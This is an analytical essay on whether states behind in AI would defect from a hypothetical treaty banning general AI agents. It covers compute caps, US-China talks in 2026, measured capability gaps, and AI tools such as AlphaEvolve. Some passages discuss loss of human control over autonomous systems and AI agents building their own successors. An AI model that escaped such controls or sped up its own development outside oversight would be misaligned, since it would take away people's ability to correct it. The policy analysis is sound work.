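# Incentives for lagging states to defect from tool-only AI treaties

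## What would a tool-only AI treaty ban, and what would it leave legal?

A tool-only AI treaty is a hypothetical agreement between states that would ban general-purpose AI agents above some level of ability and leave narrower AI systems legal. Some researchers believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task, and that governments should agree not to build one. Most of them would still allow programs that predict the shapes of proteins or steer cars, and would draw a line somewhere between these and a machine able to run a company without help.

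No tool-only AI treaty exists, so claims about how stable one would be are inferences from published proposals, formal models, or the history of arms treaties. One such claim is that states behind in AI would be tempted to break the treaty. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the treaty bans and what it leaves legal.

### Tools and general agents

A tool is an AI system that is limited to a narrow task or field and acts only as its user directs. A general agent pursues goals on its own across most fields of human work. Much of the thinking behind this distinction comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) considers the usual phrase "human-level AI" too vague to regulate and instead describes systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action),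 generality (breadth of scope, including the capacity to take on unfamiliar tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

Each property comes in degrees, and a system can have much of one and little of the others. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives examples in its chapter on what should stay legal, *Engineering the future*. An auction bot acts by itself but can only bid. A small language model will take on any subject, but without much skill. AlphaGo is superhuman, but only at the board game Go. Aguirre considers such systems the least troublesome. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and would need serious management. The ban covers systems that are high in all three.

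One reason for drawing the line there is predictability. Someone who runs a chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be sure that it will keep playing chess. Even the developers of a general system cannot foresee which tasks it will be able to do, or how it will do them; GPT-4 was trained to predict text and gained many abilities that nobody had planned. Autonomy removes the person who would have checked each step before it took effect, and superior intelligence means that person might not have understood the step anyway. If a system lacks any one of these properties, people keep some control over it, because a narrow system stays in its field, a passive one has no effect until somebody acts on its answer, and people can still outthink a weak one.

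Aguirre also has an economic reason. Only humans combine the three properties so far, so a machine that did so could replace workers wholesale where earlier software assisted them. And it could do AI research, which might speed up the making of its successors until the process ran out of control. It is this prospect that gives the general agent its place in the rivalry between states. Aguirre compares full "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a large collection of top human experts combined in one system. A government that could direct such a thing would have gained expertise in every field at once, AI included. (Aguirre doubts that any government could direct it.)

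Aguirre's term "Tool AI" covers more than the narrow tools defined above. It includes general-purpose systems of roughly human ability, such as coding assistants and "oracles" that only answer questions, as long as people make the important decisions and the builders can guarantee limits on what the system does by itself. The guarantee should be quantitative and justified, like the failure rates that engineers calculate for other safety-critical machines. The most ambitious version would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre concedes that engineers can currently prove such things only for short programs and simple properties.

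This blurs the line between legal and illegal systems. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software around it, as Aguirre notes in his survey of missing capabilities, so the same model might be legal as an assistant but illegal with different software. A treaty that allowed only narrow tools would have a clearer boundary, but it would ban many products that Aguirre would allow.

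### What the proposals would prohibit

Generality and autonomy are hard to measure from outside, so the proposals rely on measuring compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of early 2025 took around 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Aguirre proposes that governments set two hard caps, one on the compute used to train a model and one on the compute used to run it. A cap on training alone would still let developers make models more capable, because newer systems improve when they compute for longer on each question. Aguirre roughly estimates that a GPT-4-class model can match the speed of human text processing with 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, would have needed something like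 10^20 FLOP per second to keep up with competent people on a set of abstract puzzles. A cap on running compute would also limit how fast models work, which is a separate concern for Aguirre.

Few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps partly through security features built into the hardware. He also proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would shield developers of more limited systems from that liability. Individual governments could begin with oversight and liability immediately, and international agreements would come later.

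A much more detailed scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose staff have long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

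The upper threshold is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would already exceed it. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they think setting the threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

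A compute limit alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit would produce what now takes a run at the upper one. The draft would therefore also restrict research that leads towards more capable general models, along with research that would undermine verification. This is the most intrusive part of the scheme, and its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

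The MIRI draft would still leave a fairly broad range of AI legal. It explicitly exempts safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars, and its research limits are meant to be narrow enough for beneficial narrow models to keep developing. It is not strictly a tool-only treaty, because people could also keep using existing AI, including general models trained before the treaty began. Nobody could train stronger general models, and this halt might last for decades, backed by chip tracking and penalties. Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is close to the opposite of the fear that a treaty would lock in that lead.

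How hard states should compete in the AI that remains legal is a separate question. Mark Beall, a former AI policy official, told the US Congress in 2025 that there are two AI races, one in ordinary applications and one to superintelligence. In a RealClearWire opinion piece, *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), the independent AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy uses this distinction to argue that the United States should compete vigorously in the first race and make sure that nobody wins the second. Hausenloy counts narrow AI for drug discovery and drone warfare as part of the first race, and also wants the United States to protect its data and trade secrets and bring chip production home.

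That is one writer's advice and binds no government, but it describes a bargain in which countries can still compete in military uses of narrow AI while the leading country guards the knowledge that others would need to catch up. Aguirre's plan is less combative, but it also treats tools as a source of national power. It proposes a large American programme of secure software, trustworthy AI and AI-assisted science in place of a race to AGI.

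### A ban on systems already in use

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, companies were only beginning to move from assistants to agents. Most released models could not carry out complex plans with high accuracy, and Aguirre's table of AI types listed no existing example of full AGI. By December 2026 general agents are ordinary commercial products, so a treaty signed now could hardly treat them as a future invention. Companies and private users give them long tasks in software, research and office work, and the agents plan and complete much of this work with little supervision. They vary in ability, and people will disagree about which of them a given definition would cover.

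Drafters of a tool-only treaty would have to choose between a cap and a rollback. A cap would let existing agents run but forbid stronger ones, which is roughly MIRI's approach. Scher and colleagues point out that rules on training would no longer be enough once somebody had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could automate much of AI development. States would then have to control the running of models too, by more invasive means. A rollback would also withdraw systems that firms and ministries already rely on. It would be hard to verify, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide.

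The choice matters for states that are behind. Under a cap like MIRI's, a country that had already trained models above the limit could keep them, but a country that had not could never legally train its own. It could still run models that others had published for download, such as the two from DeepSeek and OpenAI named above, but it would depend on what its rivals had released before the treaty began. A rollback would apply more equal rules to the two countries, but the one with the better agents would have to give up more.

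### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from either. The United States and China, whose agreement any such treaty would need, took a first step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese statement said "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

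In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the talks was for the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, while they went on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

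Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work in practice.

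The Shenzhen pledge covers autonomy, one of Aguirre's three properties, in only one field of use. It does not limit training or ability, and it would allow a general agent that advised a human commander. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and he defended restrictions on the chips that China may buy or rent abroad. AsiaOne reported no separate session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between the two countries limits how capable an AI system either may build.

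### The defection argument

Suppose states found the political will and signed a tool-only treaty. The leader is the state with the strongest AI when the treaty is signed, and any state behind it is a lagging state. Defection means breaking the treaty, either by secretly building a banned agent or by openly withdrawing. The argument that lagging states would defect is as follows.

1. **The ban removes one field of competition.** States stop racing to build stronger general agents and go on competing in tools, military ones among them. A low limit on compute would complicate this, because it could hold back large tools as well.

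2. **The leader stays ahead in the rest.** It enters the treaty with better models, more chips and more experienced people, and unless the treaty obliges it to share them it has every reason to keep them. The argument needs this advantage to last. An advantage on the day of signature is not enough.

3. **The lagging state cannot catch up there.** Copying, buying, hiring and spending all fail to close the gap in tools, or close it too slowly for a government that feels threatened. If knowledge spreads quickly from the leader to the states behind it, the argument breaks at this point.

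4. **The banned system looks like the only route to parity.** A general agent could supply the expertise that the lagging state lacks in many fields at once, so its government comes to expect more from defection than from staying in. The government need only believe this. It could be wrong about its chances of building the agent, or of controlling it afterwards, and still break the treaty.

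## Would a ban on general agents favour the leader or the states behind it?

The defection argument assumes that a ban on general agents would lock in the leader's initial advantage, because the treaty would forbid the one technology that might overturn it. Some American officials and analysts instead expect a ban to help China, because the United States would stop advancing in the field where it is ahead and China would use the time to catch up.

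Both sides rely on claims about the present rivalry, and some of these are open to measurement.

### Why the lead might last

The most detailed account of the American lead comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a stake in that lead because it competes with Chinese developers. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic thought the lead at the time was at least several months. The paper is about policy in an open race and proposes no ban on agents, but most of the advantages it lists would still exist under a treaty.

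Compute matters most in this account. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, serve more customers and run more experiments. Researchers find more efficient methods through experiments, so an advantage in chips also becomes an advantage in methods. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

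The other advantages follow partly from this one. American laboratories earn more and raise more capital, which pays for the next generation of chips. Anthropic concedes that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but it expects the best people to keep moving to wherever the most advanced work is. Companies with many users can also learn from them, and Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed laboratories may pull ahead in at least one technical area by training directly on user feedback.

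The United States also has partial control over the supply of advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centres, so the United States depends on its allies to keep restrictions on access working.

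A tool-only treaty would leave much of the leader's advantage in place, including the American rules on chip exports unless the treaty relaxed them. But a model that can do AI research by itself and help build its successor is close to what the treaty would ban, so the leader could no longer count on such models to increase its lead.

Anthropic also believes that talks with China about AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. If the United States acted on that belief, it would negotiate when its lead was largest, which is also when a lagging state has the most reason to fear that a treaty would make the gap permanent.

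### Why the ban might cost the leader more

A limit on ability most restricts whichever state would otherwise have gone furthest beyond it. The leader has spent heavily on reaching the frontier of general AI, and a ban would stop it from using that position. A state years from building such a system would give up much less. The strength of this levelling argument depends on where the treaty sets its limit.

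The cap in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP for a training run, is low enough to remove much of the benefit of having more chips. About a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could finish such a run in a month. China has far more than that. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the country's total of roughly two million. China could therefore train many models of the largest size the treaty allowed. The United States could still run more copies of its models and try more designs, but it would lose its advantage in building the largest single model.

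Under a ban, diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge and methods to other states, would help lagging states more than it does in a race. One route is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In a race, the leader has usually moved on by the time a competitor has copied its model. If a treaty stopped the leader from building anything stronger, the copy would stay up to date. The leader could still improve its narrow tools, so copies of those would still become outdated.

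Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would want limits on AI. The first is that China is behind in large general models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains if others slow down while it tries to speed up. The second is that it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's record in nuclear arms control. They think the United States should refuse such agreements, deny China the inputs to advanced AI and develop AI as fast as it can.

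These reasons are independent of each other. A ban could help China even if China kept to it, because the leader would have stopped. China could also gain by cheating on a treaty that would otherwise have kept it in second place. Dodge and Hochberg infer the intention to cheat from China's conduct under trade agreements and from the German and Soviet cases, but other readers of the same history might see a government that evades rules when it has little to lose by it.

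If lock-in is the problem, a lagging state breaks the treaty because the terms leave it stuck behind the leader. Dodge and Hochberg predict defection for a different reason. In their account, the lagging state likes the terms and signs to slow the leader down, planning from the start to keep developing general agents in secret. Better terms might keep the first kind of state in the treaty but would do nothing to stop the second kind from defecting.

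### How Beijing received a call to slow down

In September 2026, China rejected a plan that it might have welcomed if it wanted everyone else to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Within days, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

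This counts only somewhat against Dodge and Hochberg, because Amodei had not offered equal restraint. His essay said that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to contain it.

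Chinese officials complained mainly about unequal access. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and responded to American accusations about distillation by accusing the United States of seeking to monopolise the industry. The Foreign Ministry asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" AI development (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). China's 2025 global action plan had already called for international cooperation on developing AI as well as regulating it, which Dodge and Hochberg note with suspicion.

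Qi's article, in the state-run Global Times, also gives a Chinese version of the lock-in argument. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies want everyone to slow down when they are ahead but struggling to stay there. The same page cites Mike Johnson, the US House Speaker, who said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Each man expects a pause to help the other country, which is a problem for anyone hoping to negotiate one.

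In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects the current rivalry and may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing's reaction does not show how it would treat an equal ban that came with access to chips, but a tool-only treaty that kept the present chip restrictions would look much like the package it turned down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the ABC News reporters what cooperation on safety would consist of while the United States was restricting China's access to compute.

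### How large are the gaps?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure for the lag in general AI. For each major open-weight model, meaning one whose trained files anybody can download, Raschka found the first day on which a closed model had scored as well on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

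The three-month gap is between the best model that people can download and the best that they can pay to use. Because the leading open model is Chinese, the figure is also a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, though it wasn't designed for that. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, a lag that reflects the difference between open and paid models rather than between countries. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. However, Chinese laboratories also hold models back, and Anthropic thinks they are doing so more often.

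The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger in cybersecurity than on general measures. Epoch AI reported in May that open models were on average four months behind on its general index in the first part of 2026. On its separate index of models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning, in which models had to follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

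The cyber gap may be shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute found two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

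The United States is much further ahead in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the country had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 per cent by performance but 18 per cent by number of chips, because its chips are weaker on average. (何 (2026) reported the figures in the Taiwanese press, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.) Cottier (2026) estimates, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the largest American one.

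Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, gives a narrower gap, with China holding 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. Wu's figures cover all computing, though, and the chips that matter for AI are a small and unevenly distributed part of that. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported the figures from an industry conference.

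Seven times as much AI compute has therefore given the United States a lead of some months. Anthropic says that smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation have kept Chinese laboratories close, and that the lead would grow if governments closed those routes. Ideas in AI may also spread so quickly that extra chips give only a short head start. If ideas do spread quickly through papers, staff and published models, a lead in tools under a tool-only treaty would be hard to keep even with strict export rules.

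### Better than what?

Whether a treaty hurts a lagging state depends on the baseline, which could be the race that would continue without a treaty or full parity with the leader.

Suppose that power depends on two fields, general agents and permitted tools, and that a lagging state is *g* months behind in the first and *t* months behind in the second. If general agents make up a share *s* of the competition, the state's overall gap without a ban is *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *t*. A ban removes general agents from the competition, so the gap becomes *t*. The ban therefore helps the lagging state if it is further behind in general agents than in tools, and hurts it if it is further behind in tools.

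The first row below assumes a lead of three months in general agents, which is Raschka's figure, and 6.5 months in tools, the middle of Epoch AI's range, with cybersecurity as the example of a tool. The second row replaces the three months with 18, the middle of the range Anthropic wants for the United States' lead. Both rows weight the two fields equally.

| Months behind | General agents | Tools | Overall, in a race | Overall, under a ban |
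|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps measured in late 2026 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.75 | 6.5 |
| United States secures a longer lead | 18 | 6.5 | 12.25 | 6.5 |

Based on the measured gaps, the ban makes China's position worse. If China expects Anthropic's policies to succeed, the ban nearly halves the gap it would otherwise expect. In both cases the ban leaves China 6.5 months behind rather than at parity, so China has reason to feel cheated.

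These figures are only illustrative. Epoch AI tested general models on cyber tasks, and a narrow tool built for the same tasks might show a different gap. Tighter chip controls would probably widen the gap in tools too, which would reduce the benefit in the second row. The length of a lead is also a poor measure of the power it gives. A three-month lead in a system that can do the work of thousands of experts might give a state more power than a year's lead in bug-finding software, and if so, a ban could help the lagging state even on today's figures.

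A government's interest in a ban therefore depends largely on how it expects the race to end. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that chip policy should depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) summarises their view that superintelligence would be hard to imitate quickly. A state that expects to lose such a race should strongly favour a ban. If AI levels off, followers can catch up without a treaty, so they have less to gain from one. The Brookings commentary judged in February that progress had levelled off, but this has not held up. By September Amodei was describing drastically faster progress, driven mainly by AI's growing role in building its successors.

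A lagging state could join the treaty because it was better than an AI race, then come to resent it for falling short of parity with the leader. When a government decides whether to sign, it makes sense to compare the treaty with the race, because parity is not on offer. Once the treaty is in force, that comparison may become less persuasive, because governments can only speculate about the race it prevented but can see that the leader has better tools. Chinese officials already describe the present gap in terms of hegemony and monopoly.

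China is also unusual among lagging states because it is close behind the United States. The two countries together hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. Countries with no advanced general models of their own are unlikely to win the race, so they would lose little in that field under a ban. They might well do better under a treaty, as long as they could still buy or download the tools it allowed.

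## Does a lead in narrow tools become a lead in building general agents?

A country with better narrow tools might be able to build general agents faster. If so, the leader in tools would probably win any race that followed the treaty's collapse. A lagging state that cheated in the hope of catching up could restart a race it would probably lose. Lagging states would also have more to fear from a breakout, in which the leader rushes to build the banned system before others can respond.

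Nobody has observed whether a lead in narrow tools becomes a lead in building general agents under a ban. The evidence comes from companies that build both, and from trials that researchers designed for other purposes.

### Automated search for algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented case of an AI system improving the means of making AI. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions go into a pool for another round of changes. Because the evaluator is code, the method works only where a computer can check the answer.

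Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains in Google's AI work. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs in data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code for multiplying matrices, 23 per cent faster. That cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1 per cent. It also found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip.

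The two figures for the kernel imply that it took up only about a twentieth of training time. Speeding up the kernel cannot save more than that share, so larger savings have to come from other parts of training. A saving of 1 per cent shortens a 100-day training run by a day. Ordinary research delivers another 1 per cent about every three days at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the MIRI draft cites.

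A leader could collect many such savings, and the time its engineers save may matter more than any one of them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system in designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage), a job that had previously taken people months. Gains can also be larger where engineers have spent less time improving the code. The payments company Klarna, for example, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google's accounts of its own product, but the Klarna result suggests that a follower with access to such a tool might gain more from it than the leader.

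It is unclear whether a tool-only treaty would allow AlphaEvolve. A person sets its goal and it works only on algorithms, but it runs on general Gemini models, which seem to account for much of its strength. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, worked only on matrix multiplication. For four-by-four matrices, it improved on known methods only in binary arithmetic, whereas AlphaEvolve beat a 1969 method for matrices of complex numbers. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do, so a treaty that stopped general models from improving would also hold back AlphaEvolve.

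A limit on training would not stop people from using this method, though. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that its search runs entirely on existing models, with no new training. It used OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve that appeared in 2025, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists another from March 2026. A lagging state could therefore have had the method within a year. It would still lack Google's best models, and the savings Google has found would help it less because they fit Google's own chips and code.

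### Chip design

Google also has an AI system, AlphaChip, that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as memory. Engineers have argued for years about whether it works better than older methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Google's engineers also ranked layouts for 20 blocks in a blind test. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, and the rest were ties.

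In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) drew on two other evaluations and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that improves a layout through random changes. Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had co-written one of the evaluations without disclosing it, and worked for a company that sold competing software. They said the other evaluation had skipped the system's pre-training, cut its training short, given it too little computing power and tested it on outdated designs.

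The engineers who ran that second evaluation repeated it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, later revised). This time they used Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many data-collecting processes, twice the suggested training and more modern designs. They still found that simulated annealing and human designers did better. On one test chip, annealing took about 10 hours on ordinary processors, while AlphaChip took 37 hours with eight graphics processors and many more ordinary processors than annealing used. Google has not released all the data from its original study, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by repeating that study.

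This dispute has limited importance for rival states. If the critics are right, a lagging state can get equally good layouts from old methods. If Google is right, the leader has an advantage in one stage of design, but the chip still has to be manufactured, and manufacturing is China's main shortage. The effect is also slow. Google sent the layouts for its Trillium chip to be made in October 2022, and Trillium was still its newest public TPU two years later. A lead in tools for manufacturing might help more in building general agents. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster.

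### Coding assistants

Software tools could take effect much sooner, because engineers can use them on a new project the same day. The best evidence on how much they help comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

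METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI (interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower), and the 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster (15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). Both intervals include zero effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

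These estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join the trial because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. METR therefore considers the trial only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. The speed estimate is larger partly because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. A more basic weakness is that the survey relies on self-reports, and developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage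 points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

The assistants in the first trial are close to what Aguirre's version of the treaty would allow, and they slowed experts down on familiar code. By the second trial, many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks. The underlying models improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the change came from greater autonomy. If much of it did, a ban on such agents would remove much of the benefit.

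### AI research by general agents

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are far more dramatic, but they come from general agents, so they are poor evidence of what narrow tools can do. They do measure what a strict ban would take away.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By September Claude's share had passed 90 per cent, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a company filing reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). These figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic develops AI, because more code is not always more useful. A closer measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude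 "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, in which it must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. AlphaEvolve's similar work on Gemini cut training time by 1 per cent, probably largely because experts had already spent years speeding up Gemini's code.

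In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which no coding assistant of early 2025 could have done.

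A rollback would take these agents away from the leader. Under a cap like MIRI's, the leader could keep them, although the draft's limits on research would restrict what it could legally do with them. If the treaty collapsed, the leader could immediately use them to build their successors. A lagging state with weaker agents would have good reason to fear this more than any lead in narrow tools.

### Compute and nuclear latency

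Chips are the part of a lead in narrow tools that transfers most directly to building general agents. A data centre used to design drugs or forecast the weather can train a general agent instead if it has the right kind of chips and fast enough connections between them. Changing the software takes days at most, and the training then takes weeks or months.

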